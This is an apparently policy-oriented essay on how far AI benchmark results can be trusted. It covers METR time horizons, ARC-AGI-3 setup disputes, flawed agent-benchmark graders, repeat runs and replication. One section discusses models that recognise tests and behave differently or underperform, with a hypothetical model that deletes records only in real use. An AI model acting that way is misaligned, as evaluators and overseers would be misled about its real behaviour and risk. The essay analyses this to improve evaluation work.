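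Another choice was whether to count the roughly 15% of tasks whose problem statements and solutions are on the web, since a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, or almost five of its twelve hours. Nearly all of that drop came from a small set of AI-research tasks called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0–50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that mattered most. METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of task, but Opus 4.6's estimated horizon still depends heavily on whether the RE-Bench tasks are included.

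The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of the true value, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, but METR considers the method very uncertain and could not rule out anything from no effect to a 60% cut.

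| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Private tasks and correction for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

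Most of the reasonable changes to METR's analysis lower the 50% horizon, which a reader would not learn from the headline figure and its interval. METR rightly points out that the results generally stay inside its confidence intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more than anything in the analysis. Some evidence favors one of the alternative analyses. When METR hid one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results, the curve with the same slope for every model did best.

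Dropping the shortest tasks, or giving every task equal weight, changed the horizons by less than 10%. Reporting small effects like these is also useful, because later critics then don't need to rerun the same tests.

The main difficulty now is that the tasks are too short. A 12-hour horizon was already near the upper end of the suite's range, where few tasks constrain the curve, and companies have released considerably stronger models since March. Because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, it can give little more than a lower bound for those models. METR has also compared this suite with its predecessor, which is a test on partly new data.

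### Disputes over the trend and the 80% horizon

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, examines the growth of the horizon rather than its level. METR's trend is exponential, with a constant doubling time. The reanalysis fitted that trend and three others to the results on METR's current suite. All four matched the past results about equally well but gave different forecasts.

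| Shape of the trend | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher replied that data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favour the exponential curve or a slightly accelerating one. The critic then refitted the curves to the longer record and still found little difference in fit. The longer record also has a kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve follows well, so adding the older data did not establish which curve is best.

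The critic also claimed that METR overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so an 80% horizon could refer either to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The second figure is lower because it accounts for the very hard tasks. For the most recent model in the original analysis, probably Opus 4.5, the critic's method gave about 110 minutes for a typical task and about 5 minutes for a random one. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

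METR's researchers agreed that the estimate should be for a random task rather than a typical one, but said their curve already comes close to this because they fit it to every attempt at every task of a given length. The critic conceded that METR had not calculated the typical-task figure, but did not accept that it had calculated the random-task figure. A statistician who works with METR had meanwhile built a similar model that also used random tasks, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician thought the critic's result probably differed because the critic had treated researchers' guesses at human times as exact, which made errors in the guesses look like differences in task difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had real human timings.

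The tenfold claim looks too strong because it relies on those guesses. The exchange still shows that "80% success" needs to be defined before anyone puts it in a rule.

### Ceilings in Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number and does not need human timings. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is nearly the same curve as METR's, with an estimated difficulty in place of human time.

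In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates these quantities. Barry (2026) summarises the reasons in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison of models. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each model, and from these a probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. That is less than a month of progress, since the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. The revision therefore makes little difference to the trend, though it could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

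Less than two weeks later, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified a choice that comparing old and new scores would not reveal. The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. The curve relating capability to score is almost flat near the top, so a tiny change in score there implies a large change in capability. Epoch AI's documentation gives the benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on it implies a capability of about 178, whereas 99% implies about 167. The gap equals more than nine months of progress at the recent rate. A model's other scores will reduce the effect, but the problem grows as models reach 100% on more benchmarks.

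### Levels, growth rates and thresholds

How much each of these choices matters depends on the official's question. Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the horizon doubles every four months, and a government wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months until a working month | Months until a working year |
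|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4 months | 15.2 | 29.5 |
| 9.6 hours (20% lower) | 4 months | 16.5 | 30.8 |
| 12 hours | 5 months | 19.0 | 36.9 |
| 12 hours | 7 months | 26.6 | 51.7 |

Cutting the level by 20% delays both dates by about 1.3 months, because the cut amounts to only a third of a doubling. An error in the doubling time adds delay with every doubling, so a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's long-run trend, delays the first date by 11 months and the second by 22.

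This reasoning works only if the error in level is the same for old and new models, but METR's error was larger for the new ones. Suppose horizons seemed to grow eightfold in a year, doubling every four months, but correcting the error lowered the last model's horizon by 20% and left the first model's unchanged. True growth would then be 6.4-fold, and the doubling time about four and a half months.

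When a rule uses a threshold, the choice of analysis can determine whether the rule applies to a model. If a law required a security review for any model with a 50% time horizon above eight hours, Opus 4.6 would need one under METR's standard method, but not if METR counted only private tasks or corrected for noise. Legislators would have to write the method into the law, or let any reasonable estimate above eight hours trigger a review.

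### The curve in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, depicts AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. It reached a very wide audience, partly because it came with forecasts whose code was published. One forecast used METR's data to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding much faster and more cheaply than a person.

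The forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 months. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so an infinite number of doublings would take 45 months.

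In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model. It pointed out that the 45-month limit does not depend on where the horizon starts or how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would reach ten years only about eight months later. The 10% figure, by contrast, matters a great deal, and the original model treated it as certain. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and another thought one and a half months. These are the waiting times under different rates of acceleration, before the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up its own development:

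| Each doubling is shorter by | Months until a horizon of 1.5 months | Months until a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 |

The physicist accepted that such a curve could serve as an approximation over a short period, but thought the reasons for choosing this one were weak. One of those reasons was that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was, which is a reason to expect slower growth.

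Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, agreed with parts of it and promised to remove the argument about release dates. An update to the model that month had already made the 10% figure uncertain. He still disagreed with the critic about method. The forecasters' better argument was that an AI able to do any task a person can do would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. The METR author who warned against overstating the precision of time horizons calls this a good argument. But it does not establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is.

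The group's later model still has this difficulty. According to METR, changing the single parameter that controls acceleration can move the date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The early dates may still be right, since horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's original paper, doubling roughly every three and a half months, which was faster than the forecasters had assumed. An official who uses such a forecast should ask for the date under several values of the acceleration parameter, because a single median date leaves out most of the uncertainty.

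### One country in an estimate of climate damage

A few bad data points can matter as much as the choice of curve. In April 2024, *Nature* published a study by researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who used past weather and economic growth in about 1,600 regions to estimate what climate change will cost. They projected that it would lower the world's economic output by 19% by mid-century, compared with a world without further warming, and by 62% by 2100. Central banks used the estimate in their risk scenarios, according to a press report quoted by Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative American blog.

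The 62% estimate was about three times as large as similar earlier ones, which was a reason to check the data for anomalies. A standard check is to remove one country at a time and repeat the calculation. A critique by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, which *Nature* published in August 2025, showed that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan. Woodward and Ballard (2025) report in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that faulty figures for 1995 to 1999 had skewed the result. Without Uzbekistan, the loss fell to 23% by 2100 and 6% by mid-century. Sorting the growth rates from lowest to highest would also have revealed the problem. Kun.uz's *Nature journal retracts high-profile climate study after major data errors found* (2025) reports that the study had Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000, whereas the World Bank's worst year for the country in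 four decades was a decline of 0.2%.

The authors corrected the Uzbek data, changed their method and estimated a mid-century loss of 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), PIK takes full responsibility for the error and says the authors will submit a new version for peer review.

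Simply leaving out Uzbekistan gives 6%, so much of the revised 17% depends on how the authors repaired the data and what else they changed. The revised figure's closeness to the original 19% therefore does not show that the original was robust. A central bank would need to see the result after each change separately before relying on either number.

In a second critique, the researcher Christof Schötz argued that the climate study had understated its uncertainty. Regions in the same economy tend to boom and slump together, so 1,600 regions contain much less information than 1,600 independent cases would. METR allows for a similar problem by resampling whole families of tasks. Schötz argued that properly correcting for the links between regions would make the climate study's results statistically insignificant. The revised analysis allows for links between nearby regions, but Schötz told Retraction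 Watch (2025) that it still does not account for strong links between regions that are further apart. The authors replied that the links weaken with distance. Removing countries one at a time would not have exposed this problem, because the links affect the margin of error even when no single country is decisive.

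## Repeating an evaluation on the same model

The critics of the climate study reanalysed existing figures, but someone who doubts a model's test score can also run the test again and collect new answers. Two careful teams that do this often get different scores. An official then needs to know whether the difference comes from chance, the test setup (the prompts, tools, budgets, software and grader) or a change in the model. The EU's Code of Practice treats agreement between such runs as part of reproducibility, even though the second team collects new answers instead of reanalysing the old ones.

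### Why two teams get different scores

| Source of difference | How it shows | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | The model passes a question in one run and fails it in the next | Run each question several times and report the spread |
| Sample of questions | The score moves when a team draws other questions on the same subject | Use more questions and report an interval that allows for the draw |
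| Prompts | Rewording an instruction changes the score | Publish the exact prompts and try several rewordings |
| Tools | The model fails at steps that a code interpreter or search tool would handle | List the tools and test with and without them |
| Computing budget | The score rises with more attempts or longer reasoning | Fix the budget, or report scores at several budgets |
| Grader | People disagree with the automatic marks | Have people mark a random sample, and use one grader for all models |
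| Silent model updates | Scores on unchanged questions jump on a particular date | Record the model version and provider, and re-run a reference set regularly |
| Leaked questions | The model does better on published questions than on equally hard new ones | Keep questions private and block web access during the test |

Randomness is hard to remove completely. Language models normally choose each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary because of how a provider's computers group requests, according to *Best Practice*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan.

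The same guidance warns that two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One may store the model's parameters less precisely to save money, or cut off long inputs. A tester may not know that this has happened.

The number of attempts can affect a score more than any of the factors above. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of solving it at least once in three tries. Two teams could therefore correctly report 30% and 66% for the same model.

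Grading errors are a less obvious source of distortion. Suppose an automatic grader rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time will score 27%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 86.5%. The errors reduce the gap between the models from 70 percentage points to 59.5. Running the test again with the same grader will give much the same wrong scores.

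### The margin of error on one score

The invented model from the first section found 120 of 200 security flaws, or 60%. If the 200 exercises are a random sample of unrelated exercises, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the square root is 0.035 and the interval is about ±7 points, or 53% to 67%.

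Test questions often come in related groups, such as five flaws in one program or five questions about one document. Like the linked regions in the climate study, related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For groups of m questions whose results have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 200 questions then provide as much information as about 67 unrelated ones, and the interval widens by a factor of √3 to about ±12 points, or 48% to 72%.

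The draft rule in that example required a security review for models above 50%. Only the narrower interval lies entirely above that threshold, so an official should ask how the questions are grouped before treating the 60% as clear evidence.

Both intervals are meant for an official who cares about flaws in general, not only the 200 in the test. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because another draw of questions could have been easier or harder.

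The difference affects how a team should spend its budget. Suppose the invented model always solves 100 of the exercises, never solves 60, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 40, so only its results on those 40 vary between runs.

| What the team wants to know | 95% interval from one run | 95% interval from five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 exercises | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |
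| Accuracy on similar exercises, if unrelated | ±6.8 points | ±6.2 points |

Repeating the test five times cuts the first interval by more than half but barely changes the second. A team that wants to generalise usually gains more from adding new exercises than from rerunning the old ones.

### When a second score is a failure to reproduce

For a re-run on the same questions, a checker can count the questions whose result changed in either direction and multiply the square root of that count by 1.96. If the changes are due to chance alone, the net change will be below this number about 95% of the time.

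In the invented case, about 20 of the 40 uncertain exercises would change between two runs. The limit is then 1.96 × √20, or about nine exercises (4.4 points). If the model lost 14 exercises and gained 6, its score would fall from 60% to 56%, which is within the limit. If it lost 16 and gained 4, its score would fall to 54%, and the result would have failed to reproduce. This check requires the result for every exercise, which is a good reason to ask for more than the total score.

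A second team that writes its own questions has to allow for the luck of both draws. For a score near 60% on 200 questions, the limits are:

| Questions in the second test | Largest difference that chance readily explains |
|---|---|
| The same 200, of which 40 are uncertain | 4.4 points |
| 200 new, unrelated questions | 9.6 points |
| 200 new questions in groups of five, correlation 0.5 | 16.6 points |

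If the second team followed the documented setup, a difference larger than the 95% limit for chance variation should count as a failure to reproduce. About one in twenty properly run comparisons will exceed that limit by chance, so the team should repeat the test before announcing a failure. If the team used different tools or a larger budget, the difference may reflect that change.

A repeat result within the limit is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. A test with 200 new, unrelated questions would miss a real ten-point drop nearly half the time. If the questions came in related groups, it would miss the drop almost four times in five. The invented model's fall from 60% to 49% on new exercises looked unlikely to be luck, because chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. If both sets of exercises had come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within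 each group, that figure would be about 20%.

Two runs can also agree statistically but lead to opposite decisions. Scores of 52% and 49% differ by much less than the limit for new questions, but only the first triggers a review if the threshold is 50%. Policymakers have to specify whether the threshold applies to the score itself or to one end of its interval.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2% of them. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

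Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger setup, more computing for each problem, or a different set of problems. The benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290 between the two tests. Chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a 15-point gap less than once in ten thousand tries if the two sets were equally hard.

The model had also changed. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks and had tested the December version, also said the released model was different. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but most readers remembered the 25%.

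Some critics suspected that leaked problems had helped, because OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on them, and testing a different model with less computing power could account for the gap. Nobody published a test that changed one factor at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Both figures are long out of date as measures of AI ability. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The case still shows why a score should be reported with the exact model version. A regulator relying on the December figure would have overestimated the public product, while the April figure would have led them to underestimate what OpenAI already had in its laboratory.

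### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, changing only the test setup changed the score of a leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3 by about 30 points. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a model needs compared with people. The model scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

The dispute over the setup began in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and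 summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also produced about one-sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that standardized settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. By September it was reporting results from both kinds of setup.

| Model and games | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games, run by OpenAI | 13.3% | 38.3% |
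| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best adapted run scored higher than the best standard run and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. Extra reasoning made much more difference on the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with reasoning switched off. A team that varied only the reasoning effort would therefore have judged its importance differently depending on which software setup it used.

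The setup can even change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that the 100% came from an adapted setup. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 79% to 70.3%, according to two November 2026 posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

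Companies tend to feature the higher figure in their announcements. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, without naming the setup in that sentence. An official who copied the sentence into a briefing would leave out the information needed to repeat the result.

### Fixed setups and best elicitation

A fixed setup is right for comparing models or tracking progress over time, because a change in scores is easier to attribute to the models when they all get the same prompts, tools and budget. Scores on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 can also still rise, whereas scores on the adapted version have almost no room to improve.

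But an identical setup can suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder reports that part of the July argument was about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked newer features. ARC Prize and OpenAI also have different aims, both reasonable, that lead to different tests. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down, while OpenAI thinks a test should resemble the products people use.

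To estimate an upper limit on risk, an evaluator needs to elicit the strongest performance it can from the model, because someone who wants to misuse the model will not stick to the standard prompt. The evaluator should try several setups, supply useful tools and allow a large budget. In another of ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code and wrote a maze solver, a combat planner and other small programs for a single game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is often what a risk assessor wants to measure.

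Suppose a rule exempted models that scored below 20% on some dangerous skill. A model like GPT-5.6 Sol, with 13.3% on one setup and 38.3% on another, would be exempt only if the evaluator stopped at the first setup. Even the highest score an evaluator finds is a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may find a better setup later. A safety threshold should leave a margin for this.

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If a team tries 20 equally good prompts on the invented test, with the same 40 uncertain exercises, and reports the best result, luck alone will raise the score by about three points. The network's guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning the setup and 20–30% for the final score.

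If only a quarter of 200 questions are kept for the final test, the interval around a 60% score grows from ±7 points to ±14. According to the guidance, its percentages are a starting point, and the absolute number of questions matters more. A team with only 200 questions might do better to tune on a different benchmark and keep most of the 200 for the final test.

The guidance calls for the same scoring rules and graders for every model, regardless of how the team prompts it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a higher score reflects better answers or more lenient grading.

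### Faulty scoring in agent benchmarks

Using the same grader for everyone does not help if it scores incorrectly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examines benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It reports faults in the tasks or scoring that could make an agent's measured performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

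One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service. In some tasks the customer asks for something that company policy forbids, so the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged. The scoring program checked the database and gave credit to an agent that returned an empty response. An agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the airline tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, gave credit for some incorrect repairs because it ran too few tests on each one.

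Re-running an evaluation does not remove these faults. Repeating τ-bench a hundred times would give a more precise score, but that score would still include credit for doing nothing. An easy safeguard is to run an agent that does nothing, and another that answers at random, before testing a real one. If either scores well above what guessing should earn, the scoring needs to be fixed. People should also read some of the runs marked as passes, since teams naturally look harder at failures.

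Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist. Applying it to CVE-Bench, which tests how well agents exploit software flaws, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. This is evidence that the checklist can improve a test, though it comes from one benchmark and the checklist's own creators.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with a reliable grader, a test can measure behaviour that does not occur outside the test. A model may recognise an evaluation from invented company names, unusually tidy files or a familiar question format, and may then behave differently.

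Suppose a model wrongly deletes a company's records in 5% of real sessions, but never when the company looks fictional. A team runs 200 sessions with a fictional company and sees no deletions, and a second team repeats the test with the same result. No deletions in 200 sessions suggests a rate below about 1.5%, but only for sessions that look like the test. The rate in real sessions is more than three times that limit.

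The same problem can affect tests of ability. If a model underperforms when it recognises a test, its score will understate the risk, and repeated runs will produce the same wrong figure.

The network asks evaluators to search the transcripts for remarks showing that the model suspects a test, and to report them with the results. It also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this as an open research problem. A team can gather some evidence by running matched versions of a task with and without the cues that suggest a test, or by comparing test behaviour with records of ordinary use. If the two versions give different results, the original score is a poor guide to real use, but matching results do not rule out the problem, because the team may have failed to remove the cue the model was responding to.

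### American and international guidance

Official advice on evaluations is recent and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff who test models, and covers how to choose and run a benchmark and how to analyse and report the results. Its recommendations for evaluators are to define their objective, document the settings, check for bugs, report uncertainty and limit their claims to what the test supports. It also suggests publishing transcripts and the results for individual questions.

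NIST appears not to have finalized the draft. The network's guidance cited the January version in July, and NIST's news list showed no final version in early December. By then, NIST was taking comments on a separate draft about uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do.

NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. It mainly proposes a type of statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. NIST applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks and often obtained narrower intervals than the usual methods give. These intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, which the method offers some ways to check. Evaluators who cannot defend those assumptions should use the usual methods.

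The network's guidance builds on the NIST draft and is mainly for independent evaluators who run existing tests. It recommends keeping full logs of the model and the grader, with the model version, provider, code version and settings, and comparing early results with published scores to detect a badly served model. The two to five questions it suggests for this comparison could reveal a complete breakdown, but not a ten-point drop in the score.

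The guidance does not cover interpreting results or testing agents, although many of its practices also apply to agents. The omission of agents is a large gap for policy, because some of the most worrying skills, such as breaking into computer networks, involve agents working over many steps. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers uplift studies as well as benchmarks, and it directly addresses companies with duties under the EU's AI Act. Its suggestions are preliminary and non-binding.

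### One accuracy figure and unreliable behaviour

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on accuracy and pays too little attention to reliability. It explains that two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which a user can learn to avoid, while another may fail unpredictably.

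Two agents can have the same 70% success rate but differ in how consistently they pass each task. If the first always passes the same 70% of tasks, it will pass those tasks in all five runs of an evaluation. If the second has a 70% chance of passing each task on each run, it will pass only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of tasks in all five. A company that needs a task done correctly every day would have much more use for the first agent, but could not identify it from the accuracy figure alone.

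The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, but the researchers' combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with technical faults but failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Average scores also did not reflect how much harm the failures did, since a badly formatted answer and a deleted database each count as one failure.

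The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they come from a small set of benchmarks and models that newer ones have replaced. The gap may have narrowed since. Faulty scoring also affected some of the measures. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. These limitations do not weaken the case for reporting several runs, which follows from the arithmetic.

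NIST's statistical report already answers part of the objection. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, but when they faced the same question again, their results were more consistent on word problems about simple tables than on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. An evaluator following that report would publish this difference in consistency, but the 800-2 draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

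### What published results leave out

Most public results lack details that another team would need to repeat the evaluation. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The output length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

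Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the model's developer and independent testers, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the independent entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the database did not capture, so these figures measure only what a reader can readily find.

Independent repetition is also rare. Of the pairs of models and benchmarks, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of results differed by more than 5%. These groups are few and unlikely to be typical, and many compare different setups, so they don't show that half of all evaluations fail to reproduce. Reuel and colleagues also use the same 5% threshold for every benchmark, however few questions it has. On a 30-question test, a net change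 of two answers exceeds it.

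## Seeking the same result in new data

Repeating a test on the same model can show that a score is stable, but researchers need a replication to show that the finding holds for other tasks, people or models. Replication is a stronger check than re-running the original code or varying the analysis because new data can expose a fluke. If the original sample was unusual by chance, anyone who reuses it will probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

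### Passing one criterion and failing another

A replication almost never matches the original figure exactly, so somebody has to decide how close the two must be. Suppose a study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25 between two traits, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The example is invented, but its four numbers are medians from SCORE's replication study, which Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

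| Criterion | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | Its 95% interval, 0.02 to 0.18, excludes zero | Pass |
| The two studies together show an effect | Combined correlation of 0.14, clearly above zero | Pass |
| The new effect is within the range that chance in both samples allows | Range of 0.09 to 0.39 | Narrow pass |
| The new effect is inside the original's interval | Interval of 0.12 to 0.37 | Fail |
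| The original effect is inside the replication's interval | Interval of 0.02 to 0.18 | Fail |

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.25 between two traits, and a repeat with new data finds 0.10. Someone who only wanted to know whether the traits are related would call the repeat a success, but someone who had to act on the size of the effect would call it a failure, because the first correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation between people and the second for only 1%.

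Tyner and colleagues judged their results by thirteen criteria for successful replication, with success rates ranging from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from combining the old and new evidence, which counts the original result a second time. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's interval. A larger replication has a narrower interval, so better data make that criterion harder to pass. Researchers should therefore choose a criterion that suits the decision at hand before they see the results.

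### Three audits of published findings

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 authors, reported its attempts to replicate 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Its teams used the original materials where they could and recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting the published effects. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one. On average, the effects in the replications were about half as large as in the original studies.

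Critics replied that some replications had departed too far from the originals. One, for example, tested Italians' attitudes towards African Americans, while the original study tested Americans' attitudes. A later project repeated ten of the studies whose original authors had objected to the replication plans, this time using plans that experts had reviewed in advance. The median correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.37 in the originals, so poor planning does not explain most of the failures in that group.

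Economists did somewhat better in 2016, when a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading journals. Each replication had at least a 90% chance of detecting the original effect. Eleven of the 18 (61%) succeeded, and the replicated effects averaged about two-thirds of the original size. Because there were so few experiments, the 95% interval for the success rate is wide, from about 39% to 80%.

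In SCORE's much broader study, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed. They found a significant effect in the same direction as the original for 151 claims (55%). The rate is 49% when each paper counts equally. Economics had a lower rate than psychology this time (42.5% against 49%), though the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

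Tyner and colleagues drew the papers at random, but teams could attempt only the studies they had the money and skills to repeat. They also tested only positive findings, so some effects were bound to be smaller in the new data. In a study of 206 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.137 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, such a study can reach significance only by overestimating it by more than a third. About 90% of the results in a subsample of 200 SCORE papers were significant, so journals were probably publishing many such overestimates.

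### What carries over to AI estimates

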